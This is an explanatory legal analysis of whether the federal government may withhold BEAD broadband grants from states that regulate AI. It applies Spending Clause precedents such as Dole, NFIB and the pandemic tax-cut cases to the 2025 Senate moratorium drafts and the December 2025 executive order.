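# Can the Federal Government Withhold Grants from States That Regulate AI? The Spending Clause Limits

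## The constitutional limits on conditions attached to federal grants

Since 2025, Congress and the White House have looked for ways to stop American states from regulating artificial intelligence. One way is to give certain federal grants only to states that pass no AI laws or agree not to enforce them. Whether the Constitution allows this depends on the Spending Clause, the part of Article I, Section 8 from which Congress draws its power to spend for the general welfare and to attach conditions to the money. The Supreme Court has read that power broadly for ninety years, but it has also limited funding conditions, which are the requirements a state must meet to receive or keep a grant.

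A funding condition differs from direct preemption, in which federal law overrides state law by its own force. If Congress preempted state AI laws by setting national rules for developers, a conflicting state law would lose its effect even in a state that took no federal money. Under a funding condition, the state law stays in force, and the state can refuse the money and keep enforcing it. If the state takes the money and breaks the terms, the federal government usually stops paying. Congress also draws on different powers for the two. To preempt state law, it must act under one of its listed powers, such as the power over interstate commerce, and it must regulate private conduct. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Supreme Court held that Congress may not simply order state legislatures to refrain from passing laws. Congress can, however, attach conditions to a grant that ask a state to do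 things Congress could not order it to do.

The AI dispute centers on the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) grant program. Congress created it in the Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act of 2021, with $42.45 billion to bring high-speed internet to places that lack it. The statute guarantees every state at least $100 million and divides most of the rest according to each state's share of the country's unserved locations. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Commerce Department, runs the program and approves each state's plan. Both the Senate's 2025 proposal for a pause on state AI laws and the executive order of December 2025 use BEAD funding to put pressure on states.

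### The tests in *South Dakota v. Dole*

The modern tests for conditions on federal grants come from the Supreme Court's decision in *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987). In the early 1980s, states set drinking ages anywhere from 18 to 21, according to John Dinan's introduction to the case for Teaching American History. In 1984 Congress told the Secretary of Transportation to withhold a percentage of highway money from any state that let people under 21 buy alcohol. South Dakota, which let 19-year-olds buy weak beer, stood to lose 5% of its funds under certain highway programs. It sued and lost by seven votes to two.

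Chief Justice William Rehnquist, writing for the majority, began from the point that Congress may use grants to pursue objectives outside its listed legislative powers. He left open whether Congress could set a drinking age directly, because the condition was valid either way. He then drew five limits from the Court's earlier cases:

1. The spending must serve the general welfare, a question on which courts "should defer substantially" to Congress.
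2. Congress must state the condition unambiguously, so that states can choose knowingly. This is the rule of clear notice.
3. The condition must bear on the federal interest in the program that the grant pays for. Lawyers call this relatedness, or germaneness.
4. No other part of the Constitution may independently bar the condition.
5. The offer must not be so coercive that "pressure turns into compulsion".

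The general welfare requirement and the independent constitutional bar seldom decide a case, which leaves notice, relatedness and coercion as the main limits. Rehnquist read the independent bar narrowly, to mean that Congress may not pay a state to do something unconstitutional, such as inflicting cruel and unusual punishment. Raising the drinking age violates nobody's constitutional rights, and presumably neither does declining to regulate AI companies.

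South Dakota barely contested relatedness, and Rehnquist addressed it in a paragraph. He wrote that safe interstate travel is one of the main purposes of highway spending. A presidential commission had found that uneven drinking ages gave young people "an incentive to drink and drive", since they commuted to border states where the age was lower. Differing state laws had therefore caused a national problem, and it occurred on the roads the grant paid for. Defenders of an AI condition on broadband money will want to show a similar link between state AI laws and broadband.

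Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, dissenting in *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), accepted the relatedness test but called the majority's use of it "cursory and unconvincing". She argued that the drinking-age condition was too broad a way to deter drunk driving, because it stopped teenagers from drinking even when they had no plans to drive. It was also too narrow, because people over 21 accounted for 84% of alcohol-related highway deaths, according to a senator she quoted. She thought the majority's reasoning would let Congress make a state move its capital on the theory that government offices should be near an interstate. She would have counted a requirement as a grant condition only if it specified how the state must spend the grant. Any other requirement would be regulation, which Congress would need another power to impose.

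O'Connor's distinction would be a problem for a broadband grant conditioned on a state's AI laws, because that condition does not tell the state how to build networks. Defenders could point out that most AI services cross state lines and that Congress can regulate interstate commerce. But *Murphy* bars Congress from using that power to command state legislatures, so defenders would still need to frame the condition as a rule for private companies.

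No other justice joined O'Connor, and later courts have not followed her. The Congressional Research Service's *Funding Conditions* (2021), a guide to the case law by the attorney Victoria Killion, describes relatedness as a "low bar" in practice. As of 2021, the Supreme Court had never struck down a condition for being unrelated to a grant's purpose. Among the federal appeals courts, the Ninth Circuit requires only "some relationship" to the purpose of the spending, and the Tenth Circuit requires only "reasonableness or minimum rationality". But in 2020 a federal district court in Colorado rejected two immigration-enforcement conditions on policing grants as insufficiently related to the program's purpose. Justice Clarence Thomas has argued for requiring an "obvious, simple, and direct relation" between condition and expenditure. Even the government's lawyer in *Dole* conceded that Congress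 could not make a grant depend on a state's adopting a one-chamber legislature.

### Clear notice and the pandemic tax condition

States have won more cases on the requirement of clear notice. The founding case is *Pennhurst State School and Hospital v. Halderman* (1981), which concerned a federal grant for services to people with developmental disabilities. The statute's findings declared that such people have a right to "appropriate treatment" in the least restrictive setting, but the Supreme Court held that a state that took the money did not have to provide it. The Court reasoned that spending legislation, much like a contract, binds a state because the state agreed to it, and a state cannot knowingly agree to terms it is unaware of or cannot determine. As the Congressional Research Service explains, Congress had used the word "condition" elsewhere in the statute when it meant to impose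 one, and had given the government no power to cut off funds if a state did not follow the findings.

The Court tightened the rule in *Arlington Central School District v. Murphy* (2006), where parents who had won a special-education case wanted the school district to pay for their expert. A congressional committee report stated explicitly that recoverable costs included expert fees, but the statute did not. The parents lost because judges must read a law that attaches conditions to federal grants as a state official would when deciding whether to accept the money.

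The closest precedent for a grant condition on state AI laws is a dispute over state tax cuts. The American Rescue Plan Act of 2021 offered the states and the District of Columbia $195.3 billion in pandemic aid. A state that accepted could not use the money to "directly or indirectly offset a reduction in the net tax revenue" resulting from a tax cut, and had to repay any money it used that way. Like a condition barring AI laws, this one offered states money for not legislating. Thirteen states sued and won in the Eleventh Circuit in *West Virginia v. U.S. Department of the Treasury* (2023).

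The court's main objection was that Congress had supplied no baseline for measuring a reduction in revenue. If a legislature cuts the sales tax rate but shoppers buy more, total receipts may match last year's. The state may still owe money if the baseline is what the old rate would have brought in. The word "indirectly" added to the ambiguity because money is fungible, so almost any federal dollar in a state's budget could be said to cover a tax cut somewhere else. The judges also gave weight to the condition's novelty and to its reach, since it applied to every tax a state levies.

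They did not demand perfect precision. In *Benning v. Georgia* (2004), the same court had upheld a condition requiring prisons to meet a demanding legal test before burdening inmates' religious practice, although nobody could predict every result. That test was a known standard, even if it was hard to apply in some cases, whereas the tax condition had no standard at all. An AI condition with a workable definition of the forbidden laws could be clear enough under *Benning*, even if some state statutes were hard to classify.

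Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi won a second case, the Fifth Circuit's *Texas v. Yellen* (2024). The trial judge had read the condition as prohibiting all tax cuts and struck it down. The appeals court thought it enough that the condition *might* do so and that the states could not tell whether it did. Government lawyers argued that the clear-notice rule only helps courts interpret whether a statute imposes a condition, and everyone agreed that this one did. The judges replied with a hypothetical health grant that no state may use "to advance injustice". Such a term is plainly mandatory, but any later administration could give it whatever meaning it liked.

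By then the Treasury had issued a rule that answered many of the open questions. It set the baseline at fiscal year 2019 revenue, adjusted for inflation, and laid out steps for deciding when an offset had occurred. Both courts held that the rule could not save the condition. The Eleventh Circuit doubted that Congress had meant to let an agency settle so large a question under a general power to issue regulations. It added that because the spending power belongs to Congress, states must be able to ascertain the condition from the statute itself. The Fifth Circuit reasoned that an agency's interpretation matters only where the statute is ambiguous, and an ambiguous condition is already invalid. The Eleventh Circuit accepted that agencies may still fill gaps in a condition that states can already understand, and that a state that takes a grant accepts the regulations in force at the time.

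Other courts have been more lenient. In *New York v. Department of Justice* (2020), the Second Circuit accepted notice from the department running a grant rather than from Congress. The Sixth Circuit sided with Tennessee and found the tax condition "impermissibly vague," as the government quoted it in *Yellen v. Kentucky* (2023), an application to the Supreme Court. But it considered a vague condition unenforceable rather than, strictly speaking, unconstitutional. The courts also split on who may sue. *Spending Clause Standing*, an article in the *Michigan Law Review*, counts five circuits that reached different conclusions on standing and the merits. The Fifth, Ninth and Eleventh let states sue over the terms of the offer without first violating them. In January 2024 the Justice Department told Congress that it would not ask the Supreme Court to review the Eleventh Circuit's decision.

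### Coercion and the Medicaid expansion

South Dakota had also argued that the drinking-age condition was coercive, citing its success. Rehnquist answered that success does not make an offer unconstitutional, and that the complaint was "more rhetoric than fact" because only 5% of some highway funds was at stake. For the next 25 years, the Supreme Court struck down no condition as coercive.

That changed with *National Federation of Independent Business v. Sebelius* (*NFIB*) in 2012. The federal government and the states jointly fund Medicaid, a health program for people with low incomes. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 required states to extend Medicaid to nearly all adults under 65 with incomes up to 133% of the poverty line. A state that refused risked losing all of its federal Medicaid money, including what it already received for existing patients.

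Seven justices found this condition coercive. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote for himself and Justices Stephen Breyer and Elena Kagan. Justices Antonin Scalia, Anthony Kennedy, Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito agreed on broader grounds, in a joint dissent from the rest of the ruling. Justices Ruth Bader Ginsburg and Sonia Sotomayor would have upheld the condition. Several appeals courts treat Roberts's opinion as binding because its grounds were narrower.

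Roberts relied partly on size. Federal Medicaid money made up more than 10% of most states' revenue, and he called the threat to remove it "a gun to the head". The highway money in *Dole* had come to less than 0.5% of South Dakota's budget, so the stakes were at least twenty times larger. (Some later opinions give the Medicaid figure as over 20%, which is total Medicaid spending and includes the states' own share.)

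Chief Justice Roberts also relied on the fact that Congress had attached new conditions to existing funding. In his view, the expansion was in substance a new health program, and states that had joined Medicaid decades earlier could not have foreseen that their existing funding would come to depend on it. Congress had reserved the right to amend Medicaid, but he reasoned that this did not allow it to transform the program and surprise states with conditions after they had accepted. He distinguished conditions on how a state uses a grant, which ensure that the money serves its purpose, from threats to other funding, which pressure a state to change its policies. A demand that a state drop its AI laws does not govern how it spends broadband money, so it is hard to defend as a mere limit on use. But a state that can turn down a new grant has a weaker basis for challenging the condition than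 one whose budget already depends on the money.

Roberts set no percentage at which pressure becomes compulsion. He followed *Steward Machine Co. v. Davis* (1937), in which the Court had likewise declined to fix the line, and said it was enough that the Medicaid threat lay beyond it wherever it was. Lower courts have had to work between the two poles:

| Case | Money at stake | Share of budget | Coercive? |
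|---|---|---|---|
| *Dole* (1987) | 5% of certain highway funds | Under 0.5% in South Dakota | No |
| *NFIB* (2012) | All federal Medicaid funds | Over 10% in most states | Yes |
| *New York v. Department of Justice* (2020) | One year's policing grant | Under 0.1% in New York | No |
| *Texas v. Yellen* (2024) | Pandemic aid | 13% in Texas, 7% in Louisiana, 31% in Mississippi | Appeals court did not decide |

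In the Texas case, the trial judge found coercion. The Fifth Circuit had some doubts, because a state that broke the tax condition would repay only the money it had misused, whereas the Medicaid threat put the entire grant at risk. Percentages alone can therefore mislead, and a court also has to consider how much a state would actually lose by refusing.

### Conditions that come from the executive

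Before applying these tests to a condition that a president or an agency wrote, a court has to ask whether Congress authorized it. According to the Congressional Research Service, the executive has no spending power of its own and can impose a condition only with authority that Congress has delegated. Without that authority, the condition violates the separation of powers even if it is clear, related to the grant and not coercive. A state can often make the same challenge under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts set aside agency action that exceeds the agency's statutory authority.

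In January 2017 President Trump ordered officials to deny federal grants to "sanctuary jurisdictions" that willfully refused to comply with a federal law on sharing immigration information. The Ninth Circuit held the order unconstitutional in *San Francisco v. Trump* (2018), because Congress had not tied the grants to that law.

Cases are harder when a statute contains language that arguably authorizes the condition. Applicants for the Justice Department's main policing grant must certify that they comply with "all other applicable Federal laws", and the department read this to include the same immigration law. The First, Third and Seventh Circuits held that the phrase covers only laws that apply to the grant or to grantees as such. The Second Circuit, in the New York case, held that it also covers laws that apply to the applicant generally, and that Congress let the department specify which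 ones. New York City asked the Supreme Court to resolve the split, but the parties dropped the case in March 2021 after the Biden administration reportedly agreed to remove the conditions.

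## The 2025 Senate proposal to tie broadband money to a pause on state AI laws

The first attempt to use BEAD against state AI laws began as direct preemption, with no grant attached. On May 22, 2025, the House passed the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a tax and spending package with a clause that would have stopped states and cities from enforcing most AI-specific laws for ten years. *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* (Frazier and Thierer, 2025) compared the clause to the 1978 law that stopped states from regulating airline prices and routes.

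Senate Republicans made the ban a funding condition because of the rules for budget reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass fiscal legislation with a simple majority instead of the 60 votes often needed to end a filibuster. The Byrd rule excludes from these bills any provision that doesn't affect the federal budget, or whose budget effect is "merely incidental" to another policy goal. The Senate parliamentarian advises on which provisions comply, and keeping one that doesn't takes 60 votes. A ban on enforcing state laws doesn't spend or raise money, but a grant with conditions at least involves spending.

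### Four weeks of revisions

Senator Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, released the first Senate text on June 5. He proposed to add $500 million to BEAD and to deny BEAD money to any state that did not comply with a ten-year moratorium. Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Budget Bill Attempts to Tie BEAD Funds to AI Regulation* (2025) reported the next day that the proposal would also let NTIA take back money it had already committed.

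The parliamentarian approved a revised version on June 21. Sources told Axios (2025) that it helped that Cruz had set aside $25 million of the new money for negotiating AI infrastructure contracts. His committee published this version on June 25 and renamed the moratorium a "temporary pause". Democrats objected that it still threatened the whole program, and the parliamentarian reopened her review. On June 27, Senate Democrats announced that she would allow the provision if its conditions applied only to the new $500 million (Axios, *Senate parliamentarian approves revised state AI pause*, 2025). A narrower draft came out the same day.

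By June 30, Cruz had reached a compromise with Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who had opposed the moratorium. They cut the pause to five years and tried to protect state laws on children's online safety and on the use of people's names, images and voices. Blackburn then dropped the deal and proposed an amendment to delete the whole section. The Senate adopted the amendment 99–1 on July 1. According to Inside Privacy, a legal blog, the Senate then passed the rest of the bill 51–50, the House accepted it 218–214 on July 3, and President Trump signed it the next day.

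| Version | Length | States barred from enforcing AI laws | BEAD money a state could lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| House, May 22 | 10 years | All | None |
| Senate, June 5 | 10 years | All, on a literal reading | Its whole grant |
| Senate, June 25 | 10 years | Those receiving BEAD commitments after enactment | Disputed |
| Blackburn–Cruz, June 30 | 5 years | Those taking part of the new $500 million | Its whole grant, but only if it took new money |

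### How the condition worked

The mechanism is easiest to follow in the Blackburn–Cruz text, the U.S. Senate's *Support for Artificial Intelligence Under the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment Program*. NTIA would have received $500 million, available until September 2030. After the $25 million for contract negotiations, $475 million remained. A state that took a share of it accepted the following terms:

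1. For five years from the bill's enactment, the state and its cities could not enforce laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce. There were exceptions, mainly for laws that help companies deploy AI and for general laws that do not burden it unduly.
2. The state had to certify in its BEAD reports that it was observing the pause. It also had to certify that the companies it funded were buying AI infrastructure through NTIA's negotiated contracts or on terms at least as cost-effective.
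3. If the state broke either term, NTIA could deobligate "grant funds awarded" to it, meaning that the agency could withdraw its legal commitment to pay.

The third term did not distinguish the new money from the old. A state that accepted a few million dollars for AI and then enforced an AI law could lose its entire broadband grant. Cruz's office did not deny this, but told Broadband Breakfast that existing money was at risk only for states that took the extra money (*Cruz, Cantwell Still at Odds on AI Moratorium and BEAD Funding*, 2025). The dispute was over whether states that declined the extra money could also lose their existing grants.

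### What California stood to lose

California is a good test of the competing readings because its AI laws were among the moratorium's main targets. Cochrane and Fitzhenry (2025), in *Senate's Rebranded AI Moratorium Is Fatally Flawed*, put the state's BEAD award at $1.9 billion and its annual budget at around $327 billion. If NTIA had divided the $475 million in the same proportions as the original program, California's share would have been about $21 million.

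On Cruz's reading, California could turn down the $21 million, keep its $1.9 billion and go on enforcing its laws. A summary from his Senate Commerce Committee, *Investing in AI and Beating China in the AI Race*, said the terms would bind a state "if - and only if" it chose to receive new money. The June 25 wording partly supported this reading, because the pause covered only states to which NTIA obligated BEAD money after the bill became law. NTIA had announced in December 2024 that it had obligated all $42.45 billion of the original money, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) Program* (2025). Cruz's office also said the Congressional Budget Office had confirmed his reading.

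Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, thought California could not avoid the condition by refusing new money. In *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding*, she pointed out that the June 25 text required every state to certify compliance, whether or not it wanted any. She also relied on a restriction on money "obligated for expenditures" by states and their subgrantees, the companies that build the networks. No state had yet committed its construction money to those companies. If each commitment counted as a new obligation, California could not spend its $1.9 billion until it stopped enforcing its AI laws. NTIA could also deobligate the money, then offer it back on the new terms or send it to a state that accepted them.

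Bullock and Arnold (2025), of the legal research group Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), reached a narrower version of this conclusion in *The AI Moratorium*. They thought that the deobligation clause "clearly and unambiguously" covered all the old money, but that the pause itself bound only states that received a new obligation. If California declined a new obligation, it would therefore be safe at first. But NTIA could withdraw its grant for another reason, such as poor performance, and any replacement would come with the AI terms.

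That risk was real in June 2025, because NTIA had just rescinded the final plans it had approved for three states and told every state to submit a new one. In *Senate May Force States to Choose Between AI Oversight and Universal Broadband*, Weiner (2025), a former NTIA chief counsel, noted that states needed further approvals to get most of their money, and that the agency does add terms when it gives them. She added that states would find its decisions unusually hard to challenge, because BEAD is exempt from the Administrative Procedure Act. She also wrote that if Congress had wanted to reach only the $500 million, it could have cross-referenced the new appropriation.

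The later drafts contained that cross-reference. In the Blackburn–Cruz version, both the pause and the certification applied only to states that received part of the new appropriation. Cantwell still argued that the Commerce Secretary could make states take the new money by refusing to approve broadband plans that left it out. The amendment did not expressly give the Secretary that power, so Cantwell was predicting how the department would use its existing authority over plans. She had some reason to worry, because Secretary Howard Lutnick had praised the June 25 version for creating "a single national standard for AI", which a voluntary program could do only if every state joined.

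### Whether states could tell what they were accepting

A court applying the clear-notice rule to the June 25 text would have asked whether a state official could tell from the statute that a state would keep its old money if it took no new money. One clause was limited to new obligations, but another required certification from everyone, and a third let NTIA withdraw any BEAD grant. Under *Arlington*, the special-education case, the committee's assurance would have counted for little because it was not in the statute.

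This uncertainty should have helped states keep their original awards. Following *Pennhurst*, a court could have held that Congress had not clearly attached the pause to the old money, and enforced the pause only against states that took new money. Following *Texas v. Yellen*, it could have refused to enforce the condition at all. The redraft removed most of this objection, but a state considering the new money would still have had to notice that the phrase "grant funds awarded" put its whole grant at risk.

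It was also hard to tell which laws a state would have to stop enforcing. The bill's definition of an automated decision system covered statistical modeling and data analytics as well as AI, if the software produced something like a score or recommendation to "materially influence or replace" a human decision. Cantwell thought this could cover insurance algorithms and the models used to set utility rates. Steve Elkins, a Minnesota legislator, told IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, that the pause would probably apply to his state's privacy law because it regulates consumer profiling, although those provisions don't contain the words "artificial intelligence". But Collin Walke, a former Oklahoma legislator who had worked on privacy legislation, did not expect the pause to apply to existing privacy laws.

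The definition of AI is very broad but not unclear. Because it includes statistical modeling, a court would not need to decide where simple statistics end and AI begins. The exceptions are less clear. Frazier and Thierer describe the House version as sparing requirements that treat AI the same way as non-AI systems performing comparable functions. Blackburn and Cruz instead protected generally applicable laws that address AI "without undue or disproportionate burden". A state attorney general would have had to guess how much burden a judge or NTIA would tolerate and what baseline they would use to measure it.

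In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing*, Cantwell gave the example of a 1991 Louisiana law on robocalls. She argued that the law would lose its protection because it treats automatic dialers differently from human callers and so is not generally applicable. Defenders of the amendment could reply that courts weigh burdens in many areas of law, and that the Eleventh Circuit accepted a demanding but familiar standard in *Benning*, the prison case. But here the standard determined whether a state could enforce much of its consumer protection code, and a state that guessed wrong could lose the whole grant. The exceptions look vulnerable under the reasoning that defeated the pandemic tax condition, although a court could reasonably find the core of the ban, on laws written specifically for AI, clear enough.

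### The link between AI laws and broadband

Congress created BEAD "to bridge the digital divide", and a state's rules on chatbots or hiring algorithms have no obvious bearing on that. Cruz's bill addressed this problem by adding the construction and deployment of AI infrastructure to the permitted uses of BEAD grants. The committee could then argue that a state taking federal money to deploy AI should not be "hindering AI deployment through needless state regulation". This resembles the argument that won in *Dole*, where Congress paid for highways and asked states to remove something that made those highways less safe.

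The argument is probably good enough for the new $500 million. Courts have required little more than a reasonable connection between a condition and the purpose of the grant, and Congress can create an AI grant program inside a broadband one. The connection here is loose, since a Colorado ban on rent-setting algorithms does not hinder data center construction. But the connection between the drinking age and highway money was loose too, and only Justice O'Connor would have struck down that condition for this reason.

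The link is weaker for the original money. Weiner noted that the bill made AI an eligible use for all BEAD funds, so defenders could have called the entire program an AI program. But states had applied for that money to build broadband networks, and a state that spent all of it on rural fiber could still lose it over an election deepfake law. Even though he wanted a pause on state AI laws, Kristian Stout called AI and BEAD "unrelated policy areas" in the International Center for Law & Economics' *Commerce Committee Should Be Wary of Tying State AI-Law Moratorium to BEAD* (2025). He thought the plan might be the "least-harmful option" given the Senate's procedural constraints. A state could have quoted that remark in court to argue that the condition was meant more to satisfy the Byrd rule than to support broadband, although judges do not usually ask why Congress chose one lawful route over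 another.

### Pressure, and terms that change midway

An optional $21 million could not coerce California, which spends that much in about half an hour. Even the state's whole BEAD award, which it would have spent over several years, equals only about 0.6% of one year's budget. That is close to the share in *Dole* and far below the Medicaid share in *NFIB*. Cochrane and Fitzhenry, who work at the conservative Heritage Foundation, opposed the plan partly because California and New York could afford to refuse the money and keep regulating, while smaller, more rural states would feel they had to comply. If they were right, the condition would have had the least effect on the states it was meant to restrain.

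States would have had a better argument about timing, since Chief Justice Roberts had also objected in *NFIB* to new conditions on existing funding. By the end of 2024, all 56 states and territories had accepted BEAD, won approval for their initial plans and received commitments for their full awards, on terms that did not mention AI laws. Adding an AI pause to that money would have been the kind of surprise Roberts described. Defenders could answer that BEAD is a one-time construction grant, that no state had yet received construction money, and that nobody would lose existing services as Medicaid patients would have. Those points make a finding of coercion less likely, but they do not answer the objection that a state cannot knowingly accept a term that did not exist when it signed.

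Under the Blackburn–Cruz text, a state could avoid putting its money at risk by declining the grant. If California had accepted, it would have put at risk about 90 times as much money as it gained. That is a bad bargain, but courts do not void a grant condition for that reason if the state could see the terms and had a real choice.

### Congress's power to do it directly

The defenders had an advantage over a president acting alone because Congress was writing the condition itself and didn't need authority from an older statute. States could refuse the terms, at least in the later drafts. And because AI products cross state lines, Congress could have used its power over interstate commerce to preempt many state AI laws. Frazier and Thierer pointed out that Congress had limited state regulation of telecommunications in 1996 and state taxes on internet access in 1998, without always replacing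 them with federal rules. If Congress can override a state law, the argument goes, it should also be able to pay the state to suspend it.

The argument answers the complaint that AI policy is none of Congress's business. It does not excuse an unclear condition, because the clear-notice rule protects a state's ability to decide whether to accept, whatever else Congress might have done. Direct preemption is also limited by *Murphy v. NCAA*, which stops Congress from giving orders to state legislatures. Omer Tene, a lawyer quoted by Bracy, saw the House ban on state AI laws as being in tension with that case. The Supreme Court explained in *Murphy* that the 1978 airline law was valid because it gave airlines a right to operate free of state rules, even though Congress had addressed it to the states. A court could likewise read a ban on state AI laws as giving AI companies a right, but Congress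 would do better to write that right into the law.

*Murphy* would have mattered a good deal if the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, read the June 5 text correctly. In *The Senate's AI Ban Applies to Every State, Not Just BEAD Recipients*, its analyst Nicole Alvarez pointed out that the moratorium was a separate subsection, under which "no eligible entity or political subdivision thereof may enforce" AI laws for ten years. In the BEAD statute, an "eligible entity" is a state or territory, whether or not it takes money. She concluded that the bill banned state AI laws everywhere and that the threats to funding only enforced the ban. On that reading, a state could not have escaped the ban by refusing the grant, so the main question would have been whether Congress had validly preempted its laws.

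Her reading of the June 5 text was the stronger one, though a court might have used the neighboring clause, headed "Receipt of funds conditioned on compliance with moratorium", to read the ban more narrowly. Her reading does not fit the later versions, because from June 25 the pause applied only to states that received BEAD money after enactment, and by the end only to those that took a share of the $500 million. Alvarez and her colleague Adam Conner therefore treated the June 25 text as a funding condition in a follow-up article, *The Senate’s AI Pause May Take Billions in State Broadband Funds Hostage* (2025), and focused on how much money it put at risk.

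Like the outright ban, the Senate proposal may have let AI companies go to court to block state AI laws. Arnold and Bullock (2025), in *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium*, argued that companies could probably have done so once a state accepted the new money, because the bill prohibited enforcement without making loss of funds the only remedy. They thought this violated the Byrd rule, since a right for outside companies is not a necessary term of a grant. It would also have raised a problem of notice, because California might have known that it was risking $1.9 billion without knowing that it was letting AI developers block its laws in court.

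## The December 2025 executive order and the remaining broadband money

Five months after the Senate removed the moratorium from its budget bill, the White House tried to use the same broadband program without Congress. Executive Order 14365, which President Trump signed on December 11, 2025, told the Commerce Department to withhold leftover BEAD money from states whose AI laws the administration considers too burdensome. *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order* (Bullock, 2025) points out that an executive order gives instructions to federal officials and cannot cancel a state law.

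Section 4 of the order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), gives the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to publish an evaluation of state AI laws that identifies "onerous" ones, meaning those that conflict with the order's policy of a "minimally burdensome" national framework. At a minimum, the evaluation must cover laws that make AI models "alter their truthful outputs" and laws that may unconstitutionally force companies to disclose information. Section 5(a) requires NTIA to issue a policy notice within the same 90 days. The notice must deny non-deployment funds to states with listed laws "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law".

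The order criticizes one state law by name, Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination. A draft that leaked in November also attacked California's SB 53, which requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety protocols. The final order dropped that passage, which Bullock thought made SB 53's listing "merely probable" instead of "virtually certain". The order protects state child-safety laws only in the legislation it asks officials to draft for Congress, so Commerce could still list one. Section 5(a) also leaves unclear whether a state could regain eligibility by suspending a listed law, although the order offers that option for other grants.

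### Where the $21 billion came from

Many states had planned to spend part of their BEAD awards on things other than building networks, such as mapping, digital literacy classes and devices for people who lacked them. On June 6, 2025, NTIA issued a notice rewriting the program's rules under the name "Benefit of the Bargain". The notice dropped a preference for fiber-optic cable, along with labor and climate requirements, and made states choose their builders again, with satellite and fixed wireless companies competing on equal terms. Construction plans became much cheaper. According to the Congressional Research Service, the notice also withdrew NTIA's approval of every non-deployment activity and promised new guidance on which ones the agency would allow.

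States therefore had about $21 billion, half the program's funding, that they did not need for construction and were not permitted to spend on anything else. The order threatens only this money. Broadband Breakfast's *Uncertain Reactions to the Executive Order on AI and BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* (2025) noted that states' construction grants would be safe. It also quoted NTIA administrator Arielle Roth, who had said a week earlier that NTIA was assuming states would "get to use their BEAD savings".

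The June rules also have legal problems. Cooley's *GAO Opinion Complicates NTIA’s BEAD ‘Benefit of the Bargain’ Rule* (2025), a law firm's alert to investors, reported that the Government Accountability Office had found a procedural misstep under the Congressional Review Act, which requires agencies to send new rules to Congress. Cooley thought the AI order added to the risk for projects that depend on BEAD money.

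### The administration's reading of the statute

The order cites subsections (e) and (f) of the BEAD statute, *Grants for broadband deployment* in the U.S. Code. Under subsection (e), NTIA decides whether the "use of funds proposed" by a state is in the public interest, carries out the purposes of the act and complies with subsection (f). Subsection (f) allows states to use the money to build networks in places with poor service, connect institutions such as schools and libraries, map coverage, wire apartment buildings and help people get online. It also allows "any use determined necessary" by NTIA's head "to facilitate the goals of the Program".

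The administration has not yet had to defend this reading in court, but the order shows what the argument would be. The order requires NTIA to explain in the notice how differing state laws endanger BEAD's networks and the AI applications that rely on them. Under this argument, AI applications give households and businesses a reason to pay for fast connections, so if state laws hold those applications back, fewer people will subscribe and the networks will do less to close the digital divide. NTIA could then conclude that sending more money to such a state is not in the public interest.

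The statute gives the order's defenders more support than the order mentions. Congress asked states for plans that include "enhancing economic growth and job creation", and it gave priority to networks able to support 5G and "other advanced services". It also let NTIA issue any guidance "necessary or appropriate" to carry out the program. Sean Conway, a former NTIA general counsel, told Broadband Breakfast that the statute gives the agency's head a lot of leeway and that a challenge on that ground could be difficult.

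Defenders can also cite past practice, because the Biden administration attached labor and climate terms to BEAD that the statute did not spell out. But the Trump administration removed those terms partly because they were "non-statutory", and the statute does not spell out a condition on state AI laws either. Unlike that condition, the labor and climate terms concerned the companies building the networks.

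### The case that NTIA lacks the authority

McGrail (2026), in *The AI Preemption Executive Order’s BEAD Strategy Faces Steep Legal Hurdles*, argued that the states have the better reading. McGrail formerly advised the deputy secretary of commerce and now works for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, so he is not neutral. His argument starts from the words "use of funds proposed", which he says direct NTIA to look at what a state wants to buy. A plan to lend laptops through rural libraries is equally useful whether or not the state regulates chatbots.

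McGrail also relied on the formula Congress wrote for dividing the money. NTIA can reject a plan that costs too much or serves the wrong places. In his view, it cannot deny a state its share altogether, because that would replace Congress's formula with the agency's preferences. If a state fails to use its money by the deadline, the statute requires that NTIA "shall reallocate" it to other states with approved plans, under the same formula. If NTIA refused Colorado its leftover money and then treated that money as unused, the agency would have to divide it among the other states by their unserved locations, and California would receive a portion regardless of its AI laws.

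The catch-all in subsection (f) gives the administration only limited support. Courts usually interpret a phrase like "any use determined necessary" in light of the items listed before it, which here all concern getting people connected. The phrase also expands what states may buy without giving NTIA new reasons to turn a state away. McGrail added that the administration's theory has no natural limit. Cryptocurrency applications also use fast networks, so under that theory NTIA could also withhold broadband money from states that regulate cryptocurrency.

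Two other provisions favor the states. Once NTIA approves a state's final proposal, it "shall make available" the rest of the state's allocation, and it had approved every state's proposal by September 2026. The statute also lists reasons for deobligating a grant: breaking the rules on distributing money to network builders, performing poorly, or spending wastefully or fraudulently. Having an AI law is not on the list. NTIA could respond that the list preserves its "other authority under applicable law", and that the final proposals it approved covered only construction. The second point is a fair reason to review how states spend the remainder, but not to refuse every possible use because of an unrelated state law.

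If a court still found the statute ambiguous, McGrail would turn to the major questions doctrine, which requires an agency that claims power over a matter of "vast economic and political significance" to point to clear authorization from Congress. The agency would be using $21 billion to influence a national dispute over AI under a statute that never mentions AI. McGrail acknowledged that courts have applied the doctrine mainly to regulation, and the government could argue that a state is free to decline a grant. He therefore also invoked the rule that Congress must be "unmistakably clear" when it displaces traditional state powers, such as consumer protection.

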